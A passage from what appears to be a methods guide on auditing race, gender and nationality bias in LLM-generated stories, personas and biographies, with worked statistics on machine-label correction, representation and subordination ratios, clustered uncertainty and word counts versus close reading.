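The last method is as precise as having a person code about 365 stories per group, a worthwhile gain for someone who has read 200. Having the machine coder label a million more stories would shrink the margin only to about ±6.1 points, because extra labels improve the estimate of how often the machine applies the code without adding information about its error rate. The corrected result also doesn't prove that the groups are equal, since a true difference of 6 points is still possible.

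The gain depends on how closely the machine's answers match the person's. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) tested a more elaborate method on 14 outcomes, with human labels for 10% of the cases. The method reduced the variance by 15% to 46% compared with using the human labels alone, which makes the margin of error about 8% to 26% smaller.

Stories can have different chances of being selected for the human sample, but the auditor has to know those chances. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related method, design-based supervised learning, that relies on these known probabilities. If a person reads every story on which several models disagree and a random tenth of the rest, each sampled story from the rest counts ten times in the correction. The auditor can't add stories she happened to notice, because nobody knows how likely she was to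 notice them.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often uncorrected machine labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 published coding tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real difference. When there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. High agreement between human coders did not predict fewer wrong conclusions. The tested models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but anyone who can choose among many models and prompts after seeing the results can still pick one that gives the result they want.

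Baumann and colleagues also found that 100 human labels alone produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added machine labels without correcting them. Correcting the machine labels also reduced false differences, but it missed many more real ones than the uncorrected mixture did. An auditor should therefore plan a human sample that could nearly support the main comparison alone, and use machine labels to narrow the margin of error.

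She should also fix the size of that sample in advance. If she keeps adding human-coded stories until the difference becomes significant, an ordinary 95% confidence interval will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents intervals that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results before stopping.

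## Comparing character roles across groups

After coding the stories, an auditor has to decide how to express the difference between the groups. Two linked studies of half a million stories show how much the results depend on that decision and on the wording of the prompts.

Shieh and colleagues collected the stories between August and November 2023 from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each of 100 prompts at its default settings. The prompts cover 15 school subjects, 15 occupations and 20 situations between partners, friends or siblings, each in a power-neutral and a power-laden version. Every prompt sets a limit of 100 words and specifies an American main character, but leaves race and gender open.

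The researchers inferred race from first names, and gender from pronouns and words like "sister". They used GPT-3.5 to extract these names and words from the stories, but at first it found only 80.4% of the gender references and often failed to distinguish singular from plural "they". After further training on 150 hand-labeled stories, it found 97.0% of the gender references.

### Who appears in the stories

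Shieh and colleagues used the power-neutral stories to measure which groups the models leave out:

representation ratio = group's share of the characters / group's share of a baseline population.

A ratio of 1 means the group is as common in the stories as in the baseline, which for most groups was the US Census. In PaLM 2's stories about personal relationships, 84.1% of the characters were white by this method. White people make up 58.9% of the US population, so the ratio is 84.1 / 58.9, or 1.43. For non-binary characters, the median ratio across models was 0.10.

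The lowest ratio for any race was 0.22, for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work. The Census figures had no category for this group, so the researchers took the baseline from a collection of Wikipedia biographies, where the group makes up 3.8% of the people. Wikipedia covers the whole world, so the 0.22 doesn't measure how far the stories depart from the American population.

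The choice of baseline can also reverse a finding. In the figures Shieh and colleagues cite, Asian people make up 6.3% of the US population but 36.4% of its software developers. If 10% of a model's fictional developers were Asian, the ratio would be 1.6 against the population and 0.27 against the occupation. Shieh and colleagues chose the population because occupational figures already reflect unequal opportunities. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) instead compared 36,000 generated descriptions of patients with published statistics on who has each disease. That makes sense for a medical text because some diseases are more common in some groups.

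### Who gives help and who receives it

For the power-laden stories, Shieh and colleagues compared the two roles:

subordination ratio = group's share of the subordinated characters / group's share of the dominant characters.

A ratio above 1 means that the group receives help or instructions more often than it gives them. The same calculation works for a single name. In the 75,000 power-laden school stories that the five models wrote, the struggling student is named Maria 13,580 times (18.1%) and the star student is named Maria 364 times (0.49%), a ratio of 37. Sarah's ratio is 0.54. The models rarely used the name Maria in the power-neutral school stories, which have only a successful student. It appears 550 times there, compared with 11,699 for Sarah.

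The ratio for a whole group depends on how the auditor handles ambiguous names. Each name counts fractionally toward several races, so every Emily adds a little to the Asian total. The stories contain so many Emilys and Sarahs that these fractions can outweigh all the characters called Priya or Mei. *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues), a later version of the study, reports a median ratio for Asian women of 0.45 in the school stories, which makes them look dominant, and 3.75 in the stories about work.

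The researchers also repeated the calculation using only names above a cutoff, such as those whose bearers are at least 60% Asian, and took the median over cutoffs from 1% to 100%. By this measure, Asian women in GPT-4's school stories had a ratio of 172.6. Few readers would picture an Asian woman when reading about a star student called Emily, so the cutoff method is probably closer to what they would notice. An auditor should report both results, since the choice of method can change a group from dominant to extremely subordinated.

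Very large ratios also depend on very small counts. Claude 2.0 portrayed Juan as subordinated 1,380 times and as dominant once, and a second dominant Juan would have halved the ratio. Even if every story were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio would run from about 250 to 55,000. Ahmed is subordinated 216 times and never dominant in the whole collection, so his ratio is infinite unless the auditor adds a small constant to both counts. Adding 1 gives 217, and adding 0.5 gives 433. Reporting the raw counts, 216 to 0, is more informative than either adjusted ratio. The study's claim that some groups are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to be subordinated depends partly on nearly empty categories, although the direction of the difference is not in doubt.

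Two of the researchers examined the roles more closely by reading 24 stories and coding them for three stereotypes: the white savior, the perpetual foreigner and the "noble savage", a pure but primitive native. They initially agreed on 75%, and allowing more than one code per story resolved most of the disagreements. In a story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class, so John, the star student, tutors her in her first language. Counting roles would add one more struggling student to the total, but it would not show that the story gives John an expertise that should be Maria's.

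Dominant roles can be stereotyped too. In 18 of the 19 stories whose dominant character is described as "Native American", that character teaches an old-fashioned hobby, such as making dream catchers. The subordination ratio counts all 19 stories in the group's favor.

### From names to nationalities

In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) searched the same 500,000 stories for the names of countries other than the United States and for words such as "Mexican". They found 26,774 stories with at least one match, but many of the matches referred to food, a language or a travel destination. The search also counted the basketball player Michael Jordan as a reference to the country.

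The researchers tested several ways of linking each mention to the right character on 611 hand-labeled examples. For subordinated characters, simple word matching found every true case (a recall of 1.00), but only 59% of its hits were correct (a precision of 0.59). The best method was a question-answering model, which reads a story and answers a question such as "What is the patient's country of origin?" After training on 200 examples, a version of GPT-4.1 Mini reached 0.98 on both measures. It still missed indirect clues, such as a mention that a character comes from Cairo.

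Matching errors would matter less if they were equally common everywhere, but they depended heavily on the type of prompt.

| | Power-neutral stories | Power-laden stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mention another country | 11,830 | 14,944 |
| Give a character that nationality | 210 | 9,050 |

An auditor who counted only the words would conclude that unequal power hardly affects how often other nationalities appear. In fact, characters with another nationality are 43 times as common in the power-laden stories. (The paper also gives a total of 9,710 such stories, 450 more than the table's two figures add up to, but a gap of that size couldn't remove the contrast.)

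Nguyen and colleagues say that 1.8% of the power-neutral stories portray immigrants, and they compare this with the 14.3% of the US population born abroad. But the 210 stories are 1.8% of the stories that mention another country, and less than 0.1% of all 250,000 power-neutral stories. Neither percentage measures the share of immigrants, since a story can include one without stating a nationality.

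In the power-laden stories, the other nationality belonged to the subordinated character 8,919 times and to the dominant one 145 times. Each story has one character in each role, so the subordination ratio is 8,919 / 145, or 61.5. Assigning a few references to the wrong character would change it a lot. If 1% of the 8,919 references really belonged to the dominant character, the ratio would fall to 38.

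About 42% of the dominant references were to Italy, and in all but two of those stories someone of Italian descent teaches a friend or partner to cook Italian food. No dominant character had an African nationality. Among subordinated characters, the most common nationalities were Mexican (18.4%), French (12.4%) and Indian (12.2%).

### How varied a country's roles are

The 50 scenarios contain 150 possible roles: 50 neutral, 50 dominant and 50 subordinated. For every country with more than 15 references, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how its characters were distributed among these roles. They then measured the difference between two countries, P and Q, with the Hellinger distance:

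H(P, Q) = √[sum of (√p_i − √q_i)²] / √2,

where p_i and q_i are the two countries' shares of role i. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for countries with no role in common. If 80% of one country's characters are patients and 20% are friends, and another country has the reverse, the distance is 0.45.

A clustering program grouped countries that were close together. For each group, the researchers calculated the entropy of the combined distribution, a measure of how varied the roles are:

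entropy = −sum of p_i × log₂ p_i.

A country whose characters are all patients has an entropy of 0. If half are patients, a quarter are students and a quarter are friends, the entropy is 1.5. With 150 roles, the maximum is 7.23, reached when all the roles are equally common. Entropy is easier to interpret when converted into the number of equally common roles that would be just as varied, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy.

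| Countries | Most common role | Entropy | Equivalent number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee of a software developer (59.3%) | 2.75 | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Doctor's patient (57.5%) | 2.90 | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Nurse's patient (50.5%) | 2.97 | 8 |
| Fourteen countries, including France, Italy, Japan and Brazil | Friend who learns a life skill (19.5%) | 4.27 | 19 |
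| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | Struggling student in a foreign language class (17.7%) | 4.66 | 25 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models give most countries of the Global Majority narrow, stereotyped roles. They define the Global Majority as the members of the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the United Nations. The two groups of patients fit this conclusion well, but Nguyen and colleagues also count five of the seven countries in the most varied group as part of the Global Majority.

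The entropy figures have two weaknesses. Combining countries that have different roles raises the entropy even if each country's range of roles is narrow. Small samples lower it, since 16 references can't fill more than 16 roles, which limits the entropy to 4 bits. An auditor can avoid both problems by calculating entropy for each country separately from random samples of equal size.

Reading the stories revealed details that the role labels leave out. In a GPT-4 story, a cardiologist called Elizabeth Osborne works in a makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala, where she saves an unnamed girl with a device she brought from the United States. The label "patient" doesn't show that the story is set abroad, that the place is poor or that the girl has no name. In another story, a nurse in Afghanistan treats a child with shrapnel in his chest. In the friendlier fourth group, John teaches Marie, who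 is French, to play poker, and they both enjoy it.

Nguyen and colleagues' reading of one PaLM 2 story is open to dispute. An American man tells his wife, a Chinese immigrant, to do the chores because men don't do them. She asks why he can't do them himself, rolls her eyes and gives in. The researchers emphasize that she gives in, but a reader could also take the story as mocking the husband.

### What the word "American" did

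The model wrote Elizabeth Osborne's story in response to a request for "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need", which specifies the doctor's nationality but not the patient's. To give the dominant character another nationality, the model has to add it to the first, as in "Italian-American", or ignore the prompt. It can make the patient Guatemalan without doing either. The ratio of 61.5 therefore compares a role whose nationality the prompt specified with one whose nationality it left open, and even a model with no bias among nationalities would probably produce a high ratio. The many subordinated French characters fit this explanation, since one would not expect the models to be biased against France.

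This objection applies much less to the differences between the countries' roles. Nearly all the references are to subordinated characters, and the prompts never specified these characters' nationality, yet Guatemalans became patients while the French became friends who learn a skill.

The confound also affects the earlier results on race. Only the dominant character in a power-laden prompt is called American, so a model might name the other character "Juan" or "Ahmed" partly because those names contrast with "American". Contrast explains less about "Jamal", a common Black American name that the models gave to 401 subordinated characters and 51 dominant ones, but it could still play a part if the models treat "American" as meaning white.

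Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the models might simply favor whichever country the prompt named. To test this, they rewrote the 50 power-laden prompts for 195 countries, as in "a software developer from Canada who mentors a new employee", and had GPT-4.1 Nano answer each one 30 times. Only 172 of the 292,500 stories gave a character a nationality other than the one in the prompt, and that character was always the subordinated one.

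The United States accounts for 21 of these, or 1.4% of its 1,500 stories. The other 194 countries together account for 151, or 0.05% of their 291,000 stories. If models placed a foreigner opposite whatever nationality the prompt named, these rates should be similar, so the results are strong evidence against that explanation. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the difference as a habit of writing Americans as the saviors of other nations. But a model may also have learned that an American's patients and colleagues are often immigrants, which is less true in most other countries.

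The experiment doesn't show how much of the 61.5 comes from the wording, because its prompts again specify only the dominant character's nationality. An auditor could test this with four versions of each prompt that label the helper, the recipient, both or neither as American. If characters of other nationalities still mostly receive help when neither character is labelled, or when only the other character is labelled American, the wording can't be the reason.

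The change of model may also have influenced the results. Nguyen and colleagues consider it unimportant because the 1.4% is close to the 1.8% in the earlier stories, which they calculate as 8,919 out of 500,000. But half of those stories were power-neutral. Among the 250,000 power-laden ones the rate was 3.6%, so the newer model gave subordinated characters another nationality only about 40% as often. The change of model or the change in wording from "American" to "from the United States" could explain this difference. The change of model doesn't affect the comparison between the United States and other countries, which used one model throughout.

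The second experiment also allows a fair comparison of dominant characters, because every country had the same scenarios. Phrases such as "mango tree" and "bustling market" were typical of stories set in the Global Majority, while "final exam" and "star student" were typical of those set in other countries. In one story, the dominant character, Karim, sells insurance in Kabul, but the story presents the city as backward, a place where insurance is "a foreign concept to many". The paper's Canadian example is about a star student in Toronto, but a story about a Canadian insurance agent would have been a better match for Karim's.

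### Uncertainty when stories share a prompt

An auditor can calculate a confidence interval for a ratio of two counts on the logarithmic scale, as Shieh and colleagues did. The standard error of log 61.5 is roughly √(1/8,919 + 1/145), or 0.084, which gives a 95% interval of 52 to 72. This interval assumes that the stories are independent, but a thousand answers to one prompt have a lot in common. For example, most of the dominant Italian characters come from the few prompts in which someone teaches a friend or partner. With slightly different prompts, these characters might not have appeared, and the ratio might have been much higher.

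The loss of information depends on how similar the stories from one prompt are. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if stories from the same prompt are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical on the feature in question. With m stories per prompt,

effective number of stories = total number / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With a modest ρ of 0.05, the results are as follows.

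| Prompts | Stories per prompt | Total | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 840 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 981 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 1,449 |

Collecting ten times as many stories from the same prompts adds very little, but doubling the number of prompts helps a lot, even if the total number of stories stays the same.

When two groups have matched prompts, any effect that a prompt has equally on both groups cancels out, so the margin of error depends on how much the difference between the groups varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose an auditor collects 100 stories per group from each of six prompts, and group A's subordination rate minus group B's is 40, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −2 percentage points. The overall rates are 37% and 30%, a difference of 7 points. If she treats the 600 stories per group as independent, the margin of error is about 5 points and the difference appears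 significant. If she instead treats the six differences as her data, the margin is 17 points and the difference is not significant.

Both margins are correct, but for different claims. The models subordinate group A more often on these six prompts. The auditor can't yet say that they would do so on other, similar prompts, because nearly all of the difference comes from one of the six.

She can use a bootstrap to get a confidence interval for a ratio. A program draws 50 prompts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the stories from each prompt it draws. It then recalculates the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. This method needs a few dozen prompts to work well.

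The auditor should also report each model's result separately, because an average over five models would make one model's pattern look general. For example, all 1,251 star students called Amari, a mostly Black name, appear in stories that PaLM 2 wrote. No interval covers languages that the auditor didn't test, either. According to Le Jeune and colleagues, harmful associations change with the language of the prompt and tend to target groups that matter locally.

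Checking for copies is worthwhile but doesn't solve the problem, because stories with different wording can still share a plot. In the study of generated patient descriptions, fewer than 0.1% of the pairs compared were near-duplicates in wording.

### Comparing many groups

Testing 195 countries at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which the patient study used, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

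To apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to m tests, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m and so on. She finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit and reports that result and all those before it as significant. Suppose ten groups give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.045, with the other four above 0.2. The limits start at 0.005 and rise in steps of 0.005, so the first four results pass. Without a correction, six would have passed, and with Bonferroni only two. The p-values must already allow for shared prompts, because the procedure doesn't correct a margin of error that is too small.

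Failing to find a difference between groups doesn't show that they are treated equally. *Who is feared and who is protected?* (2026), an audit of how generative AI portrays male and female migrants, had only five texts for each combination of language, scenario and gender. It warns that the size of the whole collection doesn't make up for this, and that some of its main comparisons can't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. To claim that two groups have equal roles, an auditor should decide beforehand the largest difference that would count as negligible, such as 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction.

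## What each method finds in the same texts

A close reading and a word count may lead to different conclusions because they cover different stories. Researchers can rule this out by applying both methods to the same texts. Muthukumarana and colleagues did this with their bedtime stories for daughters and sons, counting words in all the stories and having people compare some of the stories in pairs.

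In each prompt, a narrator such as a grandmother or an uncle asks for a short bedtime story for a daughter or a son and names the country the family comes from. Combining 16 models, 35 countries, 12 narrators, two listeners (daughter or son) and five repetitions gives 67,200 planned stories, of which 62,873 remained after refusals and failed outputs were removed. The prompts specify the listener's gender but not the hero's, so a daughter's story can be about a boy.

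### What the word counts show

Narrower word lists show what lies behind the 8.5% rise in agency words and the 6.7% drop in communion words in the sons' stories.

| Words for | Sons' stories compared with daughters' |
|---|---|
| Assertiveness | +18.9% |
| Ability | +13.0% |
| Morality | +1.7% |
| Family | −3.7% |
| Sociability | −14.4% |

The sons' stories contain less friendliness, but words for good character are about equally common in both sets of stories. Words for bad character are 19% more common in the sons' stories. Perhaps those stories have more villains, but a word count can't show whether a word like "dishonest" describes a villain or the hero.

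The sons' stories had more agency words and fewer communion words for every narrator and country. The difference in agency ranged from 0.4% when the prompt named the Philippines to 16% when it named Iran. These figures measure how the models respond to a country's name, not how families there talk to their children.

In the word counts, the gap between the sons' and daughters' stories also varied with the narrator's gender. Sociability words were about 11% less common in the sons' stories than in the daughters' when the narrator was a woman, and about 18% less common when the narrator was a man. Each gap amounts to only about one word per story.

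A single run of one model can still mislead. Across GPT-4.1's five repetitions, agency words were sometimes slightly more common in the sons' stories and sometimes in the daughters'. Communion words were more common in the daughters' stories every time.

### What people saw in fifty pairs

Three people read 50 pairs of stories. The stories in each pair came from the same model and had the same narrator and country, but one was for a daughter and the other for a son. The raters scored each pair on five qualities, from −2 (much more in story A) to +2 (much more in story B). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.758 and 0.797 for agency, communion, ability and family, which is acceptable by most standards.

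Muthukumarana and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the median human score for each pair with the difference in word counts. The correlation is 1 when the two measures rank the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Quality | Correlation between ratings and word counts | Does the 95% interval exclude zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Communion | 0.672 | Yes |
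| Agency | 0.249 | No |
| Family | 0.120 | No |
| Ability | 0.044 | No |

For communion, the word count is a fair guide to what people notice. Some of the 50 pairs shared the same model, narrator and country, but the correlation was still 0.598 when the researchers kept only one pair per combination. For ability, the word count was a very poor guide. The result for agency is less certain. With 50 pairs, a rough confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is possible.

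A likely explanation for the contrast is that stories tend to describe warmth directly, with words like "kind", "shared" and "friend", but show ability through events. A girl who notices that the river is rising and moves the goats uphill has solved a problem, though the sentence may contain no words from an ability list. Careless rating can't explain the contrast, since the raters agreed about equally well on all four qualities.

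Work was the extreme case. The career list has only eight words, and they matched only twice in all 100 stories, too few to correlate. The raters agreed closely on work, at 0.850, but that figure comes from only 13 pairs.

### Why a real shift can be invisible in a pair

Agency words differ consistently between sons and daughters, even though the word counts barely track what people see. These results are compatible because the first measures a difference between the two groups, while the second measures how well the counts match people's readings.

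The daughters' stories contain about 6.0 agency words each and the sons' about 6.5. If each word occurred independently, the difference between two stories in a pair would have a standard deviation of √(6.0 + 6.5), or about 3.5 words, which is seven times the average difference of 0.5 words. The published confidence interval for agency is only slightly wider than this assumption implies. Under the same assumption, the son's story would have more agency words in about 50% of pairs, the daughter's would have more in 39%, and the two would tie in 11%.

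With about 31,000 stories per group, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 / √31,000, or 0.02 words, so a shift of half a word is 25 standard errors from zero. With 50 pairs, the standard error is 0.5 words, as large as the shift. An auditor who counted agency words in only those pairs would have about a one-in-six chance of a significant result, and would need about 400 pairs for an 80% chance.

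The correlation measures whether the pairs with the largest differences in word counts are also the pairs people saw as most different. If the rate of agency words rose by the same small amount in every son's story, the average would rise, but the correlation would not change because the pairs would stay in the same order. A weak correlation therefore doesn't make the shift in wording any less real, but it does mean that an auditor can't describe the shift as characters taking charge more often in sons' stories.

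The average human score would address that claim more directly, but Muthukumarana and colleagues report only agreement and correlations. If scores varied by about one point from pair to pair, 50 pairs would be enough to detect an average difference of about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. Detecting a smaller difference would take more reading time.

### Why a rating scale isn't discourse analysis

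The raters read whole stories and were told not to rely on individual keywords, so their work resembles close reading much more than a word count does. But the rating scale limited what they could report.

Suppose a daughter's story is about a girl who waits on the shore while her brother rows through a storm to save the village. The protocol required raters to consider all the relevant characters, so this story could score as high on agency as one in which the girl rows. A discourse analyst would record who rows, who waits, and whether the story presents waiting as a virtue. She might also notice a pattern outside the five qualities that the scores would not show, such as the daughters' stories repeatedly ending with an apology.

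The protocol asked raters to support their scores with brief evidence from the text where possible. An analyst could develop codes from these notes, because the notes record what raters noticed before anyone reduced it to a number.

The agreement figures also have limits. All three raters were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds, and people from 35 countries might judge the stories differently. The protocol also doesn't mention hiding which story was for the son. If the raters knew, shared expectations about boys and girls could have raised their agreement.

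GPT-6 Astra, used as an LLM judge with the same criteria, did not reproduce the human ratings. Its weighted kappa with the median human score was between 0.184 and 0.359 for the four main qualities. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and isn't directly comparable with the raters' alpha, but these values are low for one of the strongest models available in 2026, and the researchers did not replace the human raters with it. The three raters may have shared a point of view that the model lacked, but until someone shows that they did, an auditor has no good reason to prefer the model's scores.

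### Short tests and realistic tasks

Lum and colleagues found that short tests like "accountant is" fail to predict bias in realistic tasks. They scored the long texts from those tasks by counting too, so their finding is not evidence that reading works better than counting.

For the realistic tasks, they requested texts about people in 40 occupations, 20 held mostly by men and 20 mostly by women. They counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and as female otherwise. This measure does not distinguish a text about a girl who becomes a carpenter through her own efforts from one about a girl whose uncle gets her the job.

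They calculated three scores for each task. Skew is the male share minus the female share, averaged over the occupations. Neutrality is the average size of that difference regardless of direction, so a higher score means more bias, despite the name. Stereotype is the share of texts that match the occupation's majority gender minus the share that don't. A model that made every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man would have a skew of 0 over a balanced list of occupations, but it would score 1 on the other two.

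The version of the study published in 2025 gives these rank correlations between the short test and the realistic tasks, across seven models:

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But someone who chooses a model by a short test needs a strong and dependable relationship, and three of the nine correlations for realistic tasks are clearly negative. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter version did best on all three short-test scores. It was the least biased in three of the nine realistic comparisons, as many as expected by chance.

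The realistic tasks didn't predict one another much better, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. Lum and colleagues also varied the wording with the Llama 2 models, and the results of the short test changed more than those of the realistic tasks. These findings don't show whether an auditor should count words in realistic texts or read them.

### Reading first and counting afterwards

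*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what the two methods can contribute together. The study compared 1,512 synthetic personas with the answers of 126 people in the United States to six questions, such as what their average day was like. A persona is a fictional person who stands in for a real one, for instance when designers imagine a product's users. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answered the same questions in the role of someone with a matching background. The prompts gave between one detail (race) and six, including age, gender and occupation.

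The researchers first read the texts closely and noticed that the models' personas kept mentioning race, while people wrote about their values, relationships and experiences. They then tested this impression with word scores, including a log-odds score that compares how common a word is in two groups of texts and allows for the uncertainty of rare words. "Resilience" was typical of the Black personas, "ancestors" of the Native American ones and "abuela" (grandmother) of the Hispanic ones. The people's most typical words were ordinary ones such as "work", "people" and "like", whatever their race.

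Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. The models received prompts like "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", whereas the human participants described themselves without first being told a race. A model that mentions being Black may just be following its prompt. The comparison between the models' personas is more convincing, because every prompt named a race. Typical words included "hiking", "town" and "honesty" for White personas, and "salsa", "roots" and "arroz" (rice) for Hispanic ones. The models still emphasized race when the prompt also gave an occupation and a relationship status that they could have written about instead.

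An auditor who measured only sentiment would have reached the wrong conclusion. The Hispanic personas had an average sentiment score of 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic people's own answers, so the models seem to describe Hispanic people more favorably than Hispanic people describe themselves. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this benevolent bias because the praise relies on a narrow set of roles, such as the survivor who is proud of her heritage.

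Embeddings measured how much the texts about one group resemble each other, which neither reading nor word lists measure well. The researchers calculated a diversity score from the distances between the embeddings of all the texts in a group. They also calculated a "novelty" score, intended to measure originality. With prompts that gave only race, the models' personas scored as follows.

| Group | Diversity | Novelty |
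|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 0.060 |
| Black | 1.388 | 0.172 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 0.246 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 0.290 |
| Native American | 1.101 | 0.334 |

The human answers had diversity scores between 1.86 and 1.97 for all five groups, so the models made the answers within every group more alike, with the smallest effect for white people. This strongly supports the claim that minority personas are interchangeable.

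The Native American personas score as the most novel, but the novelty scores rank the groups in exactly the opposite order from the scores for variety within each group. This is because novelty is defined as the absolute difference between the variety within a group and the variety within the whole collection, so a group can score as highly novel because its texts are unusually similar. After reading the texts, the researchers attributed the high scores to racial clichés, but someone who had only the numbers and their labels could have praised the models for creativity.

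### More women, described differently

Counting can also show how a group is described, if the auditor counts more than how often the group appears. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for biographies and personas of people in various occupations, without specifying gender. They assigned a gender to each text mainly from its pronouns and titles. On average, the models wrote about more women than men. An auditor who measured only the share of women might have concluded that the old bias toward men had disappeared or even reversed.

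The descriptions still differed. Mickel and colleagues identified the words typical of each gender and grouped similar words into clusters. Some clusters were at least 50% more common for one gender, including those related to compassion, empathy and inspiration, which the researchers link to stereotypes of women.

They also checked whether these differences resembled those that appear when a prompt explicitly asks for a woman or a man. For each typical word, a program found the most similar word in the list from prompts that specified a woman, then did the same with the men's list. If the average distance is 0.2 to the women's list and 0.3 to the men's, the score is −0.1, and the texts lean toward the models' usual portrayal of women. This method is related to the embedding association test, but its words come from the generated texts, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the stereotype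 in advance. The scores for women and men differed significantly.

In the first version of the paper, Mickel and colleagues also examined how the texts used the typical words, and concluded that many texts put the burden of overcoming inequality on the individual. For example, a biography might praise a woman for breaking barriers without mentioning who created them. The researchers found these passages through the word scores, but had to read them to reach this interpretation.

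Adding women can even spread the problem. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies of engineers, 40 of them about women, and calls 12 of the women (30%) an inspiration. If the developer raises the number of women to 60 and the rate stays the same, the model calls 18 of them an inspiration. The models in the study are now old, so its rates may not apply to current ones, but the arithmetic applies to any attempt to fix representation by changing only who appears.

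### The same newspapers, counted and read

The closest comparison of the two traditions uses newspaper articles, not generated stories. Baker and Levon worked separately for three weeks on how British newspapers portray different kinds of men. Baker used software to examine a whole collection of articles, and Levon read 51 of them. The findings that only one of them made show what each method is good at.

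Baker looked for collocates, words that occur together unusually often. Working-class men were often described as "self-made" or "self-educated", and middle-class men as "well-educated" or "well-dressed". The "self-" words imply that such men succeed through their own efforts, while the "well-" words leave out who provided the education and the clothes. Any of these words would look unremarkable in a single article. Baker also found that some articles treated Asian men's beards as a possible sign of terrorism, which Levon's analysis didn't mention.

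Levon found meanings that the articles never state. In one, a woman explains why she prefers her middle-class boyfriend to the upper-class men she used to date. She calls him "refreshingly direct" and "a man of action", which implies that the others were neither. A search for words near "upper-class men" would not list "indirect" or "passive", because the article doesn't use them. Levon also noticed how grammar can hide a claim. A writer who fears that Black men will never "regain control of their lives" assumes that they have lost it.

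The software made it easier to judge how widespread a pattern was. "Inarticulate" was strongly associated with "working-class man", but only because many articles repeated the same quotation from one politician. Both analysts found articles that presented middle-class men as victims of discrimination, and Baker could add that such articles were rare in the whole collection.

Some of these differences come from the samples rather than the methods. For each newspaper, Levon's sample contained the article that mentioned each kind of man most often, so he mainly read articles about these men. Baker's software also covered articles that mentioned them only in passing, which may be where most of the mentions of beards were. To separate the effect of the method from that of the sample, Baker would have had to run his software on the same 51 articles, though they would probably have been too few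 for his statistics.

### Which method suits which bias

Word counts can also pick up some of the themes that analysts find by reading. Word scores revealed the clichés about resilience and inspiration in the personas and biographies, and the word clouds for Bonil and colleagues' Portuguese stories partly matched the themes their analysts found by reading. A theme with its own vocabulary usually leaves traces in a word list.

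Such a match is independent support only if each method starts from the text itself. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, both a thematic analysis and word clouds showed that the models described characters differently after the intervention. But both used descriptive terms that a program had extracted from the stories, so both would miss anything the program missed.

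The table below compares the three methods on common kinds of bias. "Evidence" means that researchers applied the method, or a closely related one, to real texts and the result supports the entry. "Argument" means that the entry follows from how the method works, a calculation, or an invented example such as the two bakery stories. Most entries for embedding association tests are arguments, because none of the studies compared here ran a standard test on stories that people also read. The evidence about implied meanings comes from newspapers and may not fully apply to fiction.

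| Kind of bias | Word counts | Embedding association tests | Close reading with codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small shift in wording across thousands of stories | Find it (evidence) | May find it if the vectors come from the stories (argument) | Probably misses it (argument) |
| A group that rarely appears | Find it through names and pronouns (evidence) | Miss it, because they don't measure how often a group appears (argument) | Can miss it in a small sample (argument) |
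| A flattering stereotype | Find its typical words (evidence) | Can find it if they use words taken from the texts (evidence) | Finds it and can explain why it is limiting (evidence) |
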